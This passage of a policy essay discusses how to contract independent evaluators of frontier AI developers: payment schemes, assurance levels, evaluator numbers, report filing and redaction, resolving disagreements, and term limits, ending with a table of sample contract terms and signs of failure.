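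This mainly solves the problem of evaluators who don't do the work. If an evaluator tests properly but leaves out one serious fault, there is only a one in five chance that the back-checkers will repeat the relevant test. The $1 million bonus therefore does little to deter an evaluator who is offered a side payment of $5 million, and the principal still needs the threat to the licence.

Bova gives another reason to avoid bounties. In his model, auditors choose whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see this choice before they decide how safe to be. Good methods cost an auditor 1 unit. If the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught, companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, so the good auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. This problem doesn't appear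 in the running example because the chance of a fault there stays at 0.2 whatever the auditor does.

Bova recommends paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from those that fail to catch an unsafe company. A good auditor then nets 0.2, and a poor one earns nothing because companies exploit it. The scheme weakens if companies behave safely regardless, because a poor auditor keeps 1.2 while a good one nets 0.2. Planted faults would help by giving auditors something to find even when every company is safe.

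The model doesn't include bribery, and making an auditor repay one audit fee wouldn't prevent it. The government also has to discover unsafe behaviour independently to know which payments to take back. Bova acknowledges that auditors may refuse to take part if missing one fault could threaten their business.

### How many evaluators, and how deep an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

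| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

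Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. AAL-3 is very difficult today, and AAL-4 isn't yet feasible. Stating the level is useful because "audited" could otherwise mean three weeks of queries or three years of work inside the company.

The levels, though, don't require the money to come from someone other than the developer until AAL-3, which is too late for preventing collusion. A developer can influence an evaluator in a three-week audit just as it can in a three-year one, and paying evaluators from a common fund requires no new technology. Brundage and colleagues may well agree, since they want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

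AAL-3 also assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Having two evaluators per developer makes this more likely, but it uses up scarce staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. If six developers each had two teams the size of Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI, the audits would occupy 72 people, not counting back-checks.

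The shortage of qualified evaluators weakens several clauses. If only three organisations qualify, a random draw of two will repeat the previous pair a third of the time. A regulator that revokes one of their licences loses a third of its auditing capacity, and Scholl notes that governments have been unwilling to put large accounting firms out of business for a similar reason. Limits on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client are also hard to meet. Auditors in other fields typically treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence, but an evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each.

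Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the auditing and accrediting people as well as organisations. Many academics would like to work at an AI company one day, so the rules on auditors' later jobs should cover them too. Until there are more evaluators, a principal may do better with one full team and a small back-check team than with two teams that can barely staff their audits.

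### What evaluators file, and who may redact it

The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This is better than sending it to the developer first, but the developer could still see drafts. Requiring verifiers to make a sealed filing before the developer learns the findings would fix this.

Buck, who works at Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing facts that someone else supplied. He expects most of the facts in a serious risk assessment to come from the developer. If those facts are false, an honest evaluator can reach a false conclusion without any collusion. The filing should therefore separate what the evaluator measured from what the developer told it, and a senior employee should sign the developer's part.

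Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refuses access without good reason. Otherwise a developer with something to hide is better off refusing. But Buck notes that when a rating project gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little, some people at Google's AI lab found the ratings less credible. An evaluator can avoid this loss of credibility by giving its best estimate and listing refusals separately. The contract can still deny the developer a certificate until it provides the access.

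The FRONTIER Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and the developer's methods of preventing risks. The last category is too broad, since a report on failed safeguards is largely about those methods. The public version has to describe and justify each kind of redaction, and federal or state officials can ask the regulator to review it against the full text. The evaluator, who knows best what is missing, can't request a review under this clause.

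An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the public record include the reasons and any disagreement. This seems better than leaving the decision to the developer, who has reason to cut too much, or to the evaluator, who may not recognise a trade secret. SecureBio's practice of stating whether cuts materially affect its conclusions is also worth copying.

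### What follows from a disagreement

A contract has to specify what happens to the release when two evaluators disagree. In the table, each evaluator is assumed to find 80% of real faults, to wrongly report a fault in 10% of sound models, and to make mistakes independently of the other.

| Rule | Faulty models stopped | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators must report a fault | 64% | 1% |
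| One report is enough | 96% | 19% |
| A third examiner of equal accuracy settles disagreements | 90% | 3% |

The developer has to silence only one evaluator under the first rule and both under the second, but the second rule also blocks almost one sound release in five. The third rule blocks few sound models, and the developer still has to influence at least two examiners. If the evaluator who found the fault supplies the exact prompts, the third examiner can rerun them, which should improve on the 90%.

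The release has to wait in the meantime, so the contract needs deadlines. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to describe how it will correct the problems in a report, and the verifier seven more days to say whether the proposed correction is enough. A principal could use a similar timetable for the third examination and hold back only the affected feature until the examination ends.

### How long evaluators serve

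Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period. A single fixed term of about three years, which the developer can neither renew nor end early, is a reasonable compromise between expertise and independence. The evaluator then gains nothing by pleasing the developer, and its own score still affects its chances of work elsewhere. If the two evaluators start eighteen months apart, one of them always knows the company.

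Evaluators also need a way to complain during the term. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, along with sanctions for companies that retaliate. If an evaluator resigns, it should file its reasons with the keeper of the reports, so that a developer can't quietly make the work impossible and wait for a replacement.

### Sample terms and signs of failure

Before signing, the principal can ask someone to play a developer that would save $1 billion by getting a clean report, and to find the cheapest way to get one. That may well be to restrict the auditor's access or cut text from the report, in which case larger penalties for bribery won't help.

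The sample terms below assume that a regulator is the principal, that all developers pay into a common fund, and that each evaluator spends about $1 million on testing per audit. Two evaluators would cost $2.4 million per audit, and repeating a fifth of their tests would add about $400,000. Two audits a year would cost $5.6 million per developer, well within the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

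Most signs of failure are patterns across reports, and a developer with four reports a year may take years to show a pattern. A reviewer should therefore compare results across developers and evaluators, and treat any single sign as a reason to investigate.

| Clause | Sample term | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The fund draws two evaluators from its qualified list. Better back-check scores improve the odds. The developer may object to one name and must publish its reason. | The developer keeps objecting to evaluators that found faults elsewhere, or the same pair keeps coming up. |
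| Payment | The fund pays each evaluator $100,000 on filing and $1.1 million once back-checkers have reproduced a random fifth of its measurements, within the range that chance would explain. The verdict doesn't affect pay. | Evaluators with clean reports earn more than equally accurate ones with adverse reports, or nobody ever fails a back-check. |
| Other benefits | The developer may not give the evaluators or their staff money, shares, other work or jobs during the term or for two years afterwards, and may not buy or invest in an evaluator. Both sides pay a fine for a breach. | Staff move to the developer's investors or partners, or leave for the developer as soon as the two years end. |
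| Number and methods | Both evaluators run a common set of tests, then search separately with their own methods. A government institute does the back-checks and plants some faults. | The two reports share wording or omissions, or the evaluators find planted faults far more often than real ones. |
| Access | The developer grants the access listed in the contract. Evaluators record each refusal, and the regulator issues no certificate while one is outstanding. | Refusals cluster around one subject, or evaluators stop asking. |
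| Filing | Test records go to an outside keeper as the work proceeds. Both evaluators lodge sealed reports on the same day, before the developer sees any findings. The developer then has 14 days to correct errors, and the keeper retains the first version. | Conclusions become milder between versions without new evidence, or the developer prepares its response before the filing date. |
| Redaction | The regulator receives the full text. An independent reviewer decides on cuts for the public version. Each evaluator marks the cuts and states whether they affect its conclusions. | The reviewer approves nearly every request, or removes much more from adverse findings than from favourable ones. |
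| Disagreement | If one evaluator reports a fault and the other doesn't, the developer holds back the affected feature for up to 21 days while the government institute examines it and decides. The fund publishes both opinions. | Evaluators never disagree, the institute always sides with the developer, or the deadline passes without a decision. |
| False reports | An evaluator loses its licence if its records show that it found a fault and left it out. A developer that knowingly hid the fault pays $1.7 billion on top of the cost of the delay. | Incidents reveal faults that appear in the test records but not in the reports, and nobody loses a licence or pays a fine. |
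| Term | Each evaluator serves one three-year term, and the two start eighteen months apart. Only the regulator can end a term early. An evaluator that resigns files its reasons with the keeper. | Evaluators resign before difficult releases, or new ones quickly find old faults that their predecessors had tested for. |
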